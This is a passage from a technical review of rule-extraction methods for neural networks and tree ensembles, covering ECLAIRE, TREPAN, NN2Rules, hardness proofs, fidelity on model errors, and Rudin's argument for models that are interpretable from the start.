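| Breast cancer, receptor status | 22 (93.0%) | 4,141 (92.3%) | 1,573 (92.3%) | 48 (94.7%) |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 13 (89.3%) | 599 (89.3%) | 71 (89.4%) | 30 (89.4%) |
| MAGIC (gamma rays) | 58 (85.4%) | 5,143 (81.0%) | 3,617 (81.1%) | 396 (87.4%) |
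| MiniBooNE (neutrinos) | 151 (94.1%) | 263 (86.4%) | 1,183 (87.3%) | 1,485 (94.6%) |
| Letters | 468 (60.3%) | 16,203 (4.1%) | 13,144 (4.0%) | 1,219 (55.7%) |

In the XOR task, each example has ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct answer is "yes" if exactly one of the first two rounds to 1. Neither of these two numbers helps predict the answer without the other. A tree learner that chooses one test at a time therefore gains nothing by testing either of them, and the tree trained on the network's answers found no useful rules. ECLAIRE succeeded because the network's hidden layers had already combined the two numbers. However, it returned 87 rules, when two rules and an "otherwise" would be enough for the task itself.

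On MiniBooNE, a particle physics task with 130,065 examples, using the network's internal units brought almost no benefit. ECLAIRE's fidelity was half a percentage point higher than that of the tree trained on the network's answers, about as much as the results varied between splits. ECLAIRE also needed nearly ten times as many rules and took 49 minutes, compared with a minute and a half for the tree. DeepRED's rule set was smaller than ECLAIRE's, but only because it had to be pruned heavily to finish within six hours, and its fidelity was much lower. On MAGIC, another physics task, ECLAIRE gained two percentage points of fidelity over the tree with about seven times as many rules.

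A person could plausibly read the rule lists from the two medical tasks. For receptor status, 48 rules with about three conditions each matched the predictions of a 1,000-input network on 94.7% of cases. The results for tumour type are harder to interpret because 91.3% of the patients had the same type. A single rule that always predicted that type would have been more accurate than any of the four extracted rule sets.

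Letter recognition was the hardest task, with 26 possible answers. REM-D and DeepRED did little better than guessing. ECLAIRE did worse than the simple tree until Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues let it learn rules from the original inputs as well as the hidden layers. It then produced 1,842 rules, and its fidelity rose to 64.7%, which is still poor. They thought part of the problem was that each intermediate rule applies to few examples when there are many possible answers, and decision trees handle such rare cases badly.

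Much of this failure came from the tree learner, C5.0. With CART instead, the same version of ECLAIRE reached 88.8% agreement with the network using about 4,800 rules, while a CART tree trained on the network's answers reached 85.2% with about 1,100. ECLAIRE's rules contain roughly 58,000 conditions and still disagree with the network on one letter in nine.

Many of ECLAIRE's rules seem unnecessary. On MiniBooNE, using half the training examples cut extraction time and the number of rules by about half, while fidelity fell by at most half a percentage point. Dropping the least reliable quarter of the intermediate rules also had little effect.

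### Shorter lists and larger networks

Later methods produced much shorter lists for the same tasks. NeuroLogic (Geng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) analyzes only one layer of the network. For each output, it selects the hidden units that best separate examples with that output from the rest, and finds an activation threshold for each unit. It then turns the units' on/off patterns into rules. A decision tree shortens these rules, and another learning algorithm describes each selected unit in terms of the inputs.

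On MAGIC, NeuroLogic used 6 rules and reached a fidelity of 90.8%. CGXPLAIN, a 2023 method that uses linear programming, used about 7 and reached 91.5%. When Geng and colleagues ran ECLAIRE, it returned 392 rules and matched only 87.4% of the outputs, so high fidelity on this task did not require hundreds of rules. On receptor status, NeuroLogic used about 6 rules to ECLAIRE's 48, but its fidelity was two points lower. On XOR, CGXPLAIN came close to the ideal, with about 4 rules and a fidelity of 92.4%.

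The same study's comparison of rule lengths is less reliable. It lists an "average clause length" of 1,513 for ECLAIRE on MAGIC, but Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had reported about 3.8 conditions per rule. At that average, 392 rules would have about 1,500 conditions, so the larger figure appears to be the total for the whole list. NeuroLogic's figure of 3.6 must be an average per rule, because its six rules must have at least six conditions in total. To understand NeuroLogic's rules in terms of the inputs, a reader must also read the descriptions of the hidden units.

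*xDNN(ASP)* (2026) extracts rules in answer set programming, a logical language in which rules can have exceptions, and reports tests on networks with 32 to 128 hidden units. The most accurate rules were right on 94% of cases, and the network they came from was right on 96.3%. The developers also counted how often each feature appeared in the rules, which gives readers a rough picture of which features matter without having to read every rule.

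Rules for image models need a different kind of condition, since rules about single pixels would be long and very hard to interpret. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of ways to study the inner workings of networks, researchers have mainly applied a method called NeSyFOLD to convolutional networks. These contain filters, which respond to small visual patterns and can serve as natural detectors of visual concepts. Vision transformers, another type of image model, have no such filters, so a related method called NeSyViT replaces the model's final classification layer with a new layer, trained so that only a few units switch on for any image. A rule-learning algorithm then turns the on/off patterns of these units into an ordered list of rules with exceptions.

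A rule might then read "if unit 12 is on and unit 40 is off, the picture shows a bedroom". Someone still has to work out what makes unit 12 switch on. Because NeSyViT replaces the classification layer, its rules describe the modified model, which may classify some images differently from the original.

Using hidden units as conditions has allowed researchers to extract rules from much larger networks. The largest network in ECLAIRE's tests had about 130,000 weights, almost all of them between the 1,004 gene measurements and the first hidden layer. Geng and colleagues applied NeuroLogic to DistilBERT, a language model with about 66 million parameters, though the conditions in the extracted rules are hidden units, not words. For models of this kind, a short rule list explains how the hidden units lead to the output, but what activates those units has to be explained separately.

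## Extracting rules by querying the model, and how hard this is

Pedagogical methods do not use the hidden units, so they avoid the merging that made DeepRED's rule lists so long. They also work on any program that returns an output, such as a neural network or a collection of decision trees.

### TREPAN

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) describes TREPAN, a pedagogical algorithm that builds a decision tree that imitates a network.

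An ordinary tree learner divides a fixed set of examples at every test, so it chooses the lowest tests from very few examples. If it starts with 270, four even splits leave about 17 in each branch. TREPAN instead treats the network as an oracle, a source that can label any input. When a branch has too few examples, TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to that branch and uses the network to label them. In the experiments, it considered at least 1,000 examples before choosing each test.

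TREPAN generates an input by drawing a value for each feature separately, according to how often the values occur in the training data. This can produce combinations that never occur in reality, such as a 20-year-old applicant with 30 years in the same job. Some of the tree's tests may then apply only to cases that don't exist.

TREPAN always extends the branch *n* with the highest value of

reach(*n*) × (1 − fidelity(*n*)),

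where reach(*n*) is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the branch, and fidelity(*n*) is the share of those inputs on which the tree's current answer matches the network's. The product is the share of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that branch. Suppose 40% of inputs reach one branch, with a fidelity of 95%, and 10% reach another, with a fidelity of 60%. The first accounts for disagreement on 2% of all inputs and the second for 4%, so TREPAN extends the second.

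Each test can be an M-of-N condition. TREPAN starts with the best single condition and tries to improve it by adding others, one at a time. When it adds a condition, it can keep M the same, changing "at least two of a, b" to "at least two of a, b, c", or raise M too, changing "at least two of a, b, c" to "at least three of a, b, c, d". TREPAN doesn't let M-of-N tests on the same path share features if the tests offer alternative ways to pass, because generating an input that satisfies all of them could then require solving a hard logic problem.

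A branch stops growing once the queries show, with 95% confidence, that the network gives the same output for at least 95% of the inputs that reach that branch. The whole tree stops growing at a size the user chooses. Craven and Shavlik set the limit at 15 tests, which allows at most 16 paths.

### TREPAN's results and the claim that it scales

Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with C4.5, a standard program that learns trees directly from the original data. The tasks were to diagnose heart disease, classify members of Congress by their votes, recognise promoters and find stretches of DNA that code for proteins.

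| Task | Features | Network's accuracy | TREPAN's accuracy | TREPAN's fidelity | TREPAN's tests | C4.5's accuracy | C4.5's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 71.0% | 17.5 |
| Voting | 15 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 89.2% | 20.1 |
| Promoters | 57 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 84.4% | 11.2 |
| Protein coding | 64 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 90.3% | 155.0 |

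On protein coding, TREPAN's tree had 10 tests and C4.5's had 155. The limit of 15 guaranteed that TREPAN's tree would be small, so its slightly higher accuracy is more informative than its size. TREPAN's tests were longer, with 36 conditions in total. Such a tree can become far larger when rewritten as plain "and" rules. For example, a path through two separate "at least three of six" tests becomes 20 × 20 = 400 rules.

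The fidelity figures look high partly because the tree and the network are both usually right. On promoters, the tree matched the network's output on 85.7% of examples, but the correct labels matched it on 90.6%. The correct labels also predicted the network's output better than the tree did on protein coding, while the tree predicted it better on heart disease and voting.

Craven and Shavlik named scalability as a strength of TREPAN, and they had a good case for computing time. With 1,000 examples per test, a tree of 15 tests takes on the order of 15,000 runs of the network, plus the runs needed to decide when to stop. The number of runs doesn't depend on how many hidden units the network has, although each run of a larger network takes longer.

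The tree stays manageable because the user limits its size. If the network's behaviour is too complicated for 15 tests to capture, fidelity falls instead. Craven and Shavlik's experiments could not show how far it would fall for large models, because their networks had at most 40 hidden units in a single layer.

By 1999, Craven and Shavlik thought that several trends had made readable descriptions of complex models more important than ever. They argued that rule extraction could still have a significant impact if researchers worked on commonly overlooked issues.

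### Collections of decision trees

Researchers have since extracted rules from much larger models, including tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees. A random forest trains its trees separately and averages their outputs. Boosting trains trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

These models already consist of rules, since each path through a tree is a rule. But 250 trees that are each six tests deep can contain 250 × 64 = 16,000 paths, and every input follows 250 of them at once, so no single path explains the output.

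Obregon (2026), in *RCProb*, tested four ways of condensing such ensembles on 23 data sets. The ensembles had 50 to 250 trees with a depth of three to six tests. One of the methods, RuleCOSI+, collects the rules from every tree, combines the trees' rule sets in pairs, deletes rules that add little and removes unnecessary conditions. RCProb, Obregon's extension of it, also tries to give each rule a realistic probability. If only five training examples satisfy a rule and all of them have the same answer, a simple count would give that answer a probability of 100%. RCProb makes such estimates more cautious. The averages for random forests were as follows:

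| Method | Rules | Fidelity | Time to extract (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RCProb | 20.0 | 91.6% | 13.3 |
| RuleCOSI+ | 35.8 | 90.9% | 13.0 |
| inTrees | 14.9 | 88.2% | 22.0 |
| DefragTrees | 3.2 | 76.2% | 6.2 |

A list of about 20 rules can match a forest on roughly 90% of inputs, and finding it takes seconds. This is strong evidence against premise 2 for models of this size, though none of the data sets had more than 57 features or 18,000 examples.

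Obregon also trained a single decision tree directly on the data. The tree had about 28 rules, took a hundredth of a second to train and classified new examples about as well as RCProb's rules, though its probabilities were much less reliable. A bank that only wants a readable lending model with good yes/no predictions would gain little from training a forest and then extracting rules from it. Extraction is useful when a forest already makes the decisions and someone needs to know how it reaches them.

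*Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) also limited its rule sets to 25 rules so that people could examine them by hand.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison, tested 12 methods on 67 benchmark data sets and 11 simulated problems. No method was best at everything, and several failed or ran out of time on some of the data. inTrees did best overall on the classification benchmarks, while ART, which builds a new tree to resemble those in the forest, gave the most compact results.

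Mairhöfer and colleagues also warn that rules can match a forest's outputs while relying on different features. Suppose nearly all homeowners in a bank's data are over 40. Rules about age could then have high fidelity to a model that uses only home ownership. A supervisor who read them to check whether the model discriminates by age would reach the wrong conclusion and could not detect the mistake from the fidelity score.

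*A Comparison Study on Rule Extraction from Neural Network Ensembles* found that simpler rule sets had higher fidelity on 25 problems. The rule sets came from different models, and a model with simple behaviour is easier to describe both briefly and accurately, so the result doesn't mean that deleting rules makes a list more faithful.

### Models with thousands of features

A model that predicts people's gender from the Facebook pages they have liked may have tens of thousands of features, one for each page. Most people have liked only a tiny fraction of these pages, so a rule about one page applies to very few people. If many pages each contribute a little to the prediction, an accurate list of rules has to be very long. *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work on text models in which the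 extracted rules approximated the model closely but numbered in the hundreds.

Ramon and colleagues studied nine data sets with between 1,682 and 190,991 features, including data on film viewing, supermarket purchases and news posts. The models were logistic regressions, which have one weight per feature and no hidden units. Even these models are hard to understand with so many weights. They trained decision trees on the models' outputs and allowed at most 32 rules with five conditions each.

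They then grouped related features into "metafeatures", using an algorithm that finds features likely to occur together. Each original feature belongs to one group, and the value of a metafeature reflects how much of a person's activity falls into that group. A rule can then refer to an interest in a topic such as machine learning, rather than to one page about it. The model stays the same and still uses the original features.

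| Data set | Original features | Fidelity with original features | Fidelity with metafeatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr (popularity of pictures) | 190,991 | 63.2% | 83.7% |
| Libimseti (gender, from a dating site) | 166,353 | 77.2% | 94.5% |
| News posts (whether about atheism) | 41,356 | 96.4% | 96.1% |
| Facebook (gender) | 5,357 | 75.1% | 81.7% |
| Airline tweets (positive or not) | 5,183 | 90.5% | 90.8% |

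Metafeatures gave higher fidelity on eight of the nine data sets, by about six percentage points on average over all nine. On Flickr, the rules with the original features matched the model no better than always answering "unpopular" would. About 37% of the pictures counted as popular, and Ramon and colleagues set the model's threshold to predict "popular" about equally often, so always answering "unpopular" would match the model on about 63% of pictures. The 96% for news posts is almost as uninformative, because only about 4% of the posts were about atheism.

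The rules were also unstable. Ramon and colleagues drew ten random samples from each training set and extracted rules from each sample. With the original features, pairs of rule sets shared an average of 6% to 38% of the features they used, depending on the data set. Metafeatures did not reliably make the rules more stable.

Metafeatures reduce the number of rules by moving some of the explanation elsewhere, much as rules about hidden units do. The reader has to understand what each group of pages or words has in common. Ramon and colleagues assumed that the groups would make sense, but didn't test this on people. For two data sets they also tried categories defined by experts, which are easier to understand. However, fidelity was lower than with the automatic groups, and for one data set it was also lower than with the original features.

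### Finding the smallest tree

C4.5, TREPAN and most other tree learners choose the test that looks best at each step and never reconsider it. This is fast, but it can fail to find a small tree, as it did on the XOR task in the ECLAIRE experiments.

Koch, Strassle and Tan (2023), in *Properly learning decision trees with queries is NP-hard*, proved that no fast algorithm can always find a small decision tree that approximates a model, even when a small tree matches it exactly, unless all problems in the class NP have fast solutions. The algorithm can query the model on any input and also gets random examples of the inputs that matter. If a tree of size *s* computes the model's function exactly, the algorithm must find a tree no larger than *s* that agrees with the model on all but a small, fixed share of those inputs. The result holds even when *s* is at most proportional to the number of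 yes/no features.

The proof uses a problem about networks, such as towns joined by roads. The model has one yes/no feature per town and outputs "yes" if exactly two towns are on and a road joins them. A decision tree that matches this model has a path on which every town tested is off. That path can end in "no" only after the tree has tested at least one end of every road, because otherwise two untested towns joined by a road could both be on.

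Vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of towns that touches every road, is NP-hard. Koch and colleagues enlarged the function so that a small enough tree would show whether a small vertex cover exists. They then extended the argument to trees that make some errors.

The problem remains NP-hard even if the algorithm receives the model as a decision tree that is merely larger than necessary, so the difficulty does not come from the opacity of networks.

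Relaxing the requirements makes the task easier. An algorithm from 2022 finds small trees in almost polynomial time if every combination of feature values is equally likely, but real data rarely meet this condition. An older algorithm handles any distribution in time *n*^O(log *s*), where *n* is the number of features. However, its tree can be far larger than the smallest one, and may then be useless to someone who wants a readable explanation.

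### Using the network's internal representation

A method that uses a network's internals can sometimes do better than one that only queries the network. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) proves this for networks that compute a decision tree exactly and represent its steps in a particular way.

Let φ(*x*) be the list of activations of all the internal units for the input *x*. For each path *S* that starts at the top of the tree, including paths that stop partway down, let AND_S(*x*) be 1 if *x* passes all the tests on the path and 0 otherwise. The assumption is that every such path has a fixed list of weights *w*_S for which

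*w*_S · φ(*x*) = AND_S(*x*) for every possible input *x*.

One weighted sum of the activations always shows whether the input follows that path. The square root of the sum of the squared weights must also be at most some number τ, which keeps the weights small overall. This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode meaningful features as weighted sums of their activations.

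The algorithm builds candidate paths one condition at a time. It keeps a candidate only if some weighted sum of the activations can approximate the corresponding AND function. Boix-Adserà proved that only a limited number of candidates can pass this test, because small weights cannot encode many different AND functions at once. The algorithm then combines the surviving paths into the best possible tree.

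If all inputs are equally likely, the running time is polynomial in the number of features, the number of internal units, the size of the tree, τ, the maximum size of φ(*x*) and the required precision. For other distributions, it can also grow with a power of 2^*r*, where *r* is the depth of the tree. For a depth of 5, 2^*r* is 32, but for a depth of 40 it is about a trillion. This fits the result of Koch and colleagues, whose difficult functions need trees with very long paths.

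Boix-Adserà trained networks to imitate random trees with 100 yes/no features and depths of two to five. For the five trees of depth five, the most thorough search recovered four trees with 100% accuracy on the tested inputs, rounded to the nearest percentage point, and one with 97%. It checked about 540,000 candidates, while an exhaustive search would have had to check 2.5 billion. The results support the assumption for networks that have learned small trees, but provide little evidence about networks trained on real data. Those networks may not compute any small tree, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

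### Proving that a rule is correct

TREPAN only tests samples, so it can miss rare exceptions to a rule. Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* presents a way to prove that a rule always holds, without requiring the network to have any special structure. The method assumes that the rule's conditions hold but the network gives the opposite output. It then works forwards and backwards through the layers, narrowing the range of values each unit could have. If some unit has no possible value left, the assumption was false and the rule is proven. Because the method analyses each layer separately, it sometimes fails to prove a correct rule, but it never confirms a false one.

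Thrun applied this to a small network that modelled a robot arm with five joints. The rules had to say which positions were safe and which would make the arm hit the table. One rule with just two conditions covered 17% of all positions, but most were much narrower:

| Proven rules | Share of positions covered |
|---|---|
| First 10 | 30.2% |
| First 100 | 47.8% |
| First 1,000 | 61.6% |
| First 10,000 | 84.4% |

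The boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved, so straight-sided boxes can't fit it exactly, as with the slanted line between income and debts. The rules near the boundary covered smaller and smaller regions, even though the network had only five hidden units. Thrun doubted that every network has a compact and accurate rule set, and wrote that "neural networks are their own best description".

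Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, proved that checking a rule is co-NP-complete for networks of ReLU units. Because the problem is in co-NP, every incorrect rule has a counterexample with a short description that a computer can check quickly. But nobody knows a method that quickly confirms every correct rule, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

Wurm's proof turns a logic problem called 3SAT into a question about a rule. A 3SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. The corresponding network works as follows:

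1. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1.
2. For each input *x*, one value measures how far it is above one half and another how far it is below. These are 2*x* − 1 and 1 − 2*x*, with negative results replaced by 0. They stand for "true" and "false", and at most one of them is positive.
3. For each clause, the network adds up the three matching values and limits the sum to 1.
4. With *q* clauses, the output is the sum of the clause values minus (*q* − 1), or 0 if that is negative.

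The output reaches 1 only if every clause has the value 1. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is false if some choice of values satisfies all the clauses, because using that choice as the input gives an output of 1. If no choice satisfies them all, every input gives at least one clause the value 0. The other clauses add up to at most *q* − 1, so the output is 0 and the rule is correct.

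For example, if the clauses are "a or b or c" and "not a or not b or not c", setting a to 1 and b and c to 0 gives both clauses the value 1. The output is then 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which disproves the rule. A fast method for checking rules would therefore solve every 3SAT problem quickly.

### Worst cases and ordinary models

These hardness results show that any fast method will fail on some models, not that every model is hard to explain. The proofs build the hard models out of difficult puzzles, and a network trained to predict loan repayments may be much easier. Thrun's method usually finished reasonably quickly, and Obregon's extraction took seconds. But even when a method returns a long list of rules, a short one may still exist.

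Estimating fidelity takes much less computation than proving it. If the rules and the model agree on 3,000 randomly chosen inputs, we can be about 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than one in 1,000 inputs from the same source. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of features. But with 40 yes/no features, one in 1,000 of all possible inputs is about a billion, so the rules and the model could still disagree on nearly that many. A sample can also miss a group of applicants that rarely appears in the source.

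Premise 2 is therefore much weaker for approximate rules than for proven ones. A company that wants a rough description of its model can extract and test rules with little computation, but a regulator who needs a guarantee may need a very long computation. Proving an explanation of a single output can be just as hard, because "Your rent and your other loan guarantee refusal" is itself a rule about everyone with those two features.

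## What is lost when the rule set is kept small

A defender of rule extraction can accept that an exact rule set is very long and settle for a short list that matches the model most of the time, such as Obregon's lists of about 20 rules for random forests. Short lists can do this because some rules cover far more inputs than others. If someone deletes the least-used rules first, the early deletions hardly affect fidelity, but later ones tend to reduce it more.

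### Deleting the least-used rules

Lal and Mithal (2022) measured this loss on networks whose exact rule lists they could write out. Their algorithm, *NN2Rules*, is decompositional and works on features with a limited number of values. For each unit, it lists the combinations of values that switch the unit on and the formula the unit then follows, and it carries these lists forward from layer to layer. The final list matches the network on every possible input. In one toy example, a network with two hidden units that classifies tomatoes as ripe or unripe is converted into two rules: a tomato is ripe if it is red and medium-sized, or if it is red and big.

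Lal and Mithal trained networks with nine hidden units on four data sets. They listed the rules for the answer "yes", with "no" as the default, and then kept only the rules that applied to at least one training example.

| Task | Possible inputs (maximum number of rules) | Rules in exact list | Rules after pruning | Fidelity after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% |
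| Use of contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% |
| Acceptable cars | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% |

The number of rules deleted is a poor predictor of how many answers will change. On the income task, pruning removed 96% of the rules but changed fewer than 1% of the answers on new examples. Most of the deleted rules probably describe combinations of values that few real people have. On the car task, deleting only 19 of 182 rules changed 5.5% of the answers.

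The exact lists are longer than they need to be. NN2Rules takes the features in a fixed order, so a rule can use the third feature only if it also specifies the first two. In the income data, the first two features have three values each, so a rule about the third feature alone becomes nine rules. Even the pruned lists have between 134 and 553 rules, which is a lot for networks with nine hidden units.

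Every rule left after pruning is still correct, so the only errors pruning introduces are cases where the list gives "no" and the network gives "yes". A bank supervisor who reads a pruned list to check whether a model ever approves some unusual kind of applicant could miss those approvals.

### A penalty for complexity

Odense and d'Avila Garcez built the trade-off into the search itself. For each unit they examined in an image network, they looked for the M-of-N rule with the lowest value of

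L = E + βC.

E is the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree. The complexity C is the logarithm of the rule's length when written out as plain "and" rules, divided by the logarithm of the greatest length possible with that unit's inputs. C is 0 for a rule with one condition and 1 for the longest possible rule. β sets how much complexity counts against a rule. If β is 0, the most faithful rule is chosen, however long it is.

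To keep the search fast, they ranked each unit's inputs by the size of their weights and only tried rules about the strongest one, the strongest two, and so on. One unit in a network for recognising clothes receives 25 pixels, and the search returned three different rules for it as β increased:

| Rule | C | E |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 13 conditions | 0.49 | 2.5% |
| At least 3 of 4 conditions | 0.14 | 4.3% |
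| 1 condition | 0 | 13% |

The values of C follow from the formula. The paper prints the errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but they appear to be fractions rather than percentages, given its accuracy figures. If so, the first rule has the lowest loss when β is below about 0.05, and the single condition does when β is above about 0.63.

The main experiment used three networks for recognising handwritten digits, each with two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 units and an output layer. The results differed greatly between layers:

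- In the two convolutional layers, rules described the units moderately well. They could be much shorter, at little cost in fidelity, when the network used tanh units, whose output levels off at both ends, instead of ReLU units.
- The third layer was much harder to describe in both of these networks. Odense and d'Avila Garcez thought that many inputs mattered slightly, too little for any one of them to earn a place in a rule but enough to change the result together.
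- The output layer was the only one with rules they considered both accurate and easy to understand. A penalty of β = 0.1 cut the average complexity in the ReLU network from 0.7 to 0.06, while the rules' agreement with the units fell only from 99.6% to 98.7%.
- In the third network, the hidden layers had first learned to reconstruct the images. This made the 128-unit layer easier to describe, but no rule of any length was accurate for the output layer.

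Because C is logarithmic, reducing it from 0.7 to 0.06 in the output layer, which has 128 inputs, cuts the number of conditions in plain rules from more than 10²⁷ to about 200. The 98.7% figure is less impressive than it looks, because each output unit stands for one of ten digits, and a rule that always answered "not this digit" would be right about 90% of the time.

These figures also leave out the errors that build up when rules for several layers are chained, because Odense and d'Avila Garcez gave each layer its true inputs from the network. A better search might find better rules for the hidden layers. On small networks, their search came within about three percentage points of CORELS, an algorithm that finds provably optimal rule lists, but CORELS ran out of memory on a network with only 25 hidden units.

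### Fidelity on the model's mistakes

People often want an explanation because they suspect an output is wrong. Average fidelity can be a very poor guide to how well a short list of rules explains these cases.

Suppose a bank tests its model on 1,000 past applications and the model gets 60 wrong. A short rule list disagrees with the model on 50 applications, so its fidelity is 95%. If 45 of those disagreements are among the model's 60 errors, the list reproduces only 15 of the errors (25%), while it agrees with the model on 99.5% of the other 940 applications. The list is also more accurate than the model, at 98% against 94%, because there are only two possible answers and disagreeing with a wrong one gives the right one. But if an applicant complains about a wrong refusal, there is a 75% chance that the list would have approved the application and so cannot explain the refusal.

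If the model is wrong on a share *e* of inputs and the rules disagree with it on a share *d*, their fidelity on the errors is at least 1 − *d*/*e*. With 95% fidelity and a model that is wrong on 6% of inputs, this lower bound is 1 − 5/6, or 17%. If the model were wrong on 30% of inputs, the bound would be 83%. So the more accurate the model is, the less we can infer from average fidelity about how well the rules reproduce its mistakes.

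Lal and Mithal's pruned lists show the same pattern:

| Task | Network's accuracy | Fidelity on all test examples | Fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 85.4% | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 64.7% | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 98.8% | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 96.2% | 94.5% | 53.8% |

The last two percentages are rough, since they seem to be based on only 32 errors for the nursery network and 13 for the car network. A decision tree trained on the network's outputs matched 87.5% of the nursery errors, more than the pruned list did, but 38.5% of the car errors, fewer than the list did.

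The gap was even wider in Towell and Shavlik's 1993 experiments. MofN's rules matched the promoter networks on 99% of training examples but on only 10% of the examples the networks got wrong. For the overall figure to be that high, the networks must have erred on at most one or two of every hundred examples. For splice junctions, agreement on the errors was 31%.

Towell and Shavlik's account of why MofN's rules predict so well also helps explain this gap. In tests on artificial problems, they found that many weak links together could pick up chance patterns in the training data, which led the network to misclassify new examples. MofN's rules left these links out and usually needed fewer training examples than the network to classify every case correctly. Leaving the links out is useful for prediction, but they may be the most important part for someone trying to understand the network's mistakes.

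Extracted rules also gave different answers from a network on deliberately misleading images. Odense and d'Avila Garcez altered 1,000 digit images so that a network misclassified all of them. When they replaced its output layer with their most complex rules, the modified network classified 376 of the images correctly, although similar rules had matched the original output units almost perfectly on ordinary images.

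### Rudin's objection

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that such approximations should not count as explanations. An explanation that matched the model completely would make the model unnecessary, and any other explanation must be wrong about the model somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concluded that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

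Rudin also gave a real example of the mismatch that Mairhöfer and colleagues later warned about, in which an explanation uses different features from the model. US courts use a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race, and accused it of depending on race. Rudin replied that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate COMPAS even if COMPAS does not use race itself.

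Rudin's alternative was to train an interpretable model from the start. CORELS produced this one from data on defendants in Florida:

- If the person is 18 to 20 years old and male, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

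On these data, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. CORELS minimises the share of training examples the list gets wrong plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is added only if it corrects at least 1% of the examples. Odense and d'Avila Garcez's loss is similar but counts disagreements with another model instead of wrong predictions about people.

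Rudin expected simple, accurate models to exist for many tasks because a limited amount of data often fits many different models almost equally well. The larger and more varied this collection of models is, the more likely it is to include a simple one. This makes such models plausible but doesn't prove that one exists for any given task. Rudin also acknowledged that finding them can take difficult computation and expert knowledge, and that companies may earn less from a model that anyone can copy.

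### Replies to Rudin

Exact translations are an exception to the claim that every explanation is wrong somewhere. NN2Rules' 280 rules for nursery admission match the network on every input, so a nursery could use them instead of the network. The 12,802 rules for income are just as exact, but few people would call them interpretable.

It is also easy to detect when the rule and the model give different outputs in a particular case. The short loan rule from the start would approve Rosa, whom the model refuses, so a loan officer who runs both can see that the rule does not explain her refusal. When the outputs match, running both does not show whether the rule and the model reached them for the same reason. The COMPAS example is therefore a more serious problem for rule extraction than the 10% of wrong outputs.

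*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) argues that interpretable models may have limited applicability and that nobody can retrofit them to an existing system. For example, a regulator investigating past refusals has to explain the model that made them, even if a better one was available. The paper also cites a study of two public policy areas, which found that interpretable models were not necessarily easier to explain than black boxes.

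Another common reply is that explaining a black box afterwards avoids any loss of accuracy. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) notes this advantage alongside many negative results about such explanations. The strength of this reply depends on how much accuracy interpretable models lose.

### The accuracy of interpretable models

Rudin's claim was mainly about tabular data with meaningful columns, where she saw little difference between simple and complex models. Recent comparisons on such data show a gap that is often small but sometimes large. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven data sets using macro F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives every class equal weight. XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, always beat the better of a decision tree and a logistic regression, by only 0.015 on two data sets but by 0.19 on another. A neural network designed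 to be interpretable came within 0.03 of XGBoost on six of the seven and slightly beat it on one.

The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), one of the strongest interpretable methods, adds up a separate score for each feature and for some pairs of features, and people can inspect each score as a chart. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, and EBM did best overall. The other methods had no stable ranking on classification tasks, and those that search for especially small models took much longer to train. The study included no black-box models, but it cites *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) as strong evidence that interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

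*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared EBM with black boxes on 51 carefully chosen data sets. It used Elo ratings, which depend on how often one method beats another. EBM scored 1,292 and the leading method 1,569, so the leader would beat EBM in about five out of six comparisons. Elo does not measure the size of each win, but *TabArena* also reports "improvability", which *TabPFN-3* (2026) defines as how much lower the best method's error is than the given method's, in percent, averaged over the data sets. Improvability was 14.4% for EBM and 6.4% for the leader. If the best method's error on a task were 10%, these figures would correspond to errors of about 11.7% for EBM and 10.7% for the leader.

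Black boxes have improved since then. Tabular foundation models, which learn from huge numbers of artificial tables and make predictions for a new table without further training, now lead the rankings. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 98 classification tasks, in which the best of these models scored 1,405 and the best linear method scored 949. That gap implies a win rate of about 93% for the foundation model. Linear models are much simpler than EBM, so this result does not show how far EBM now trails the leaders.

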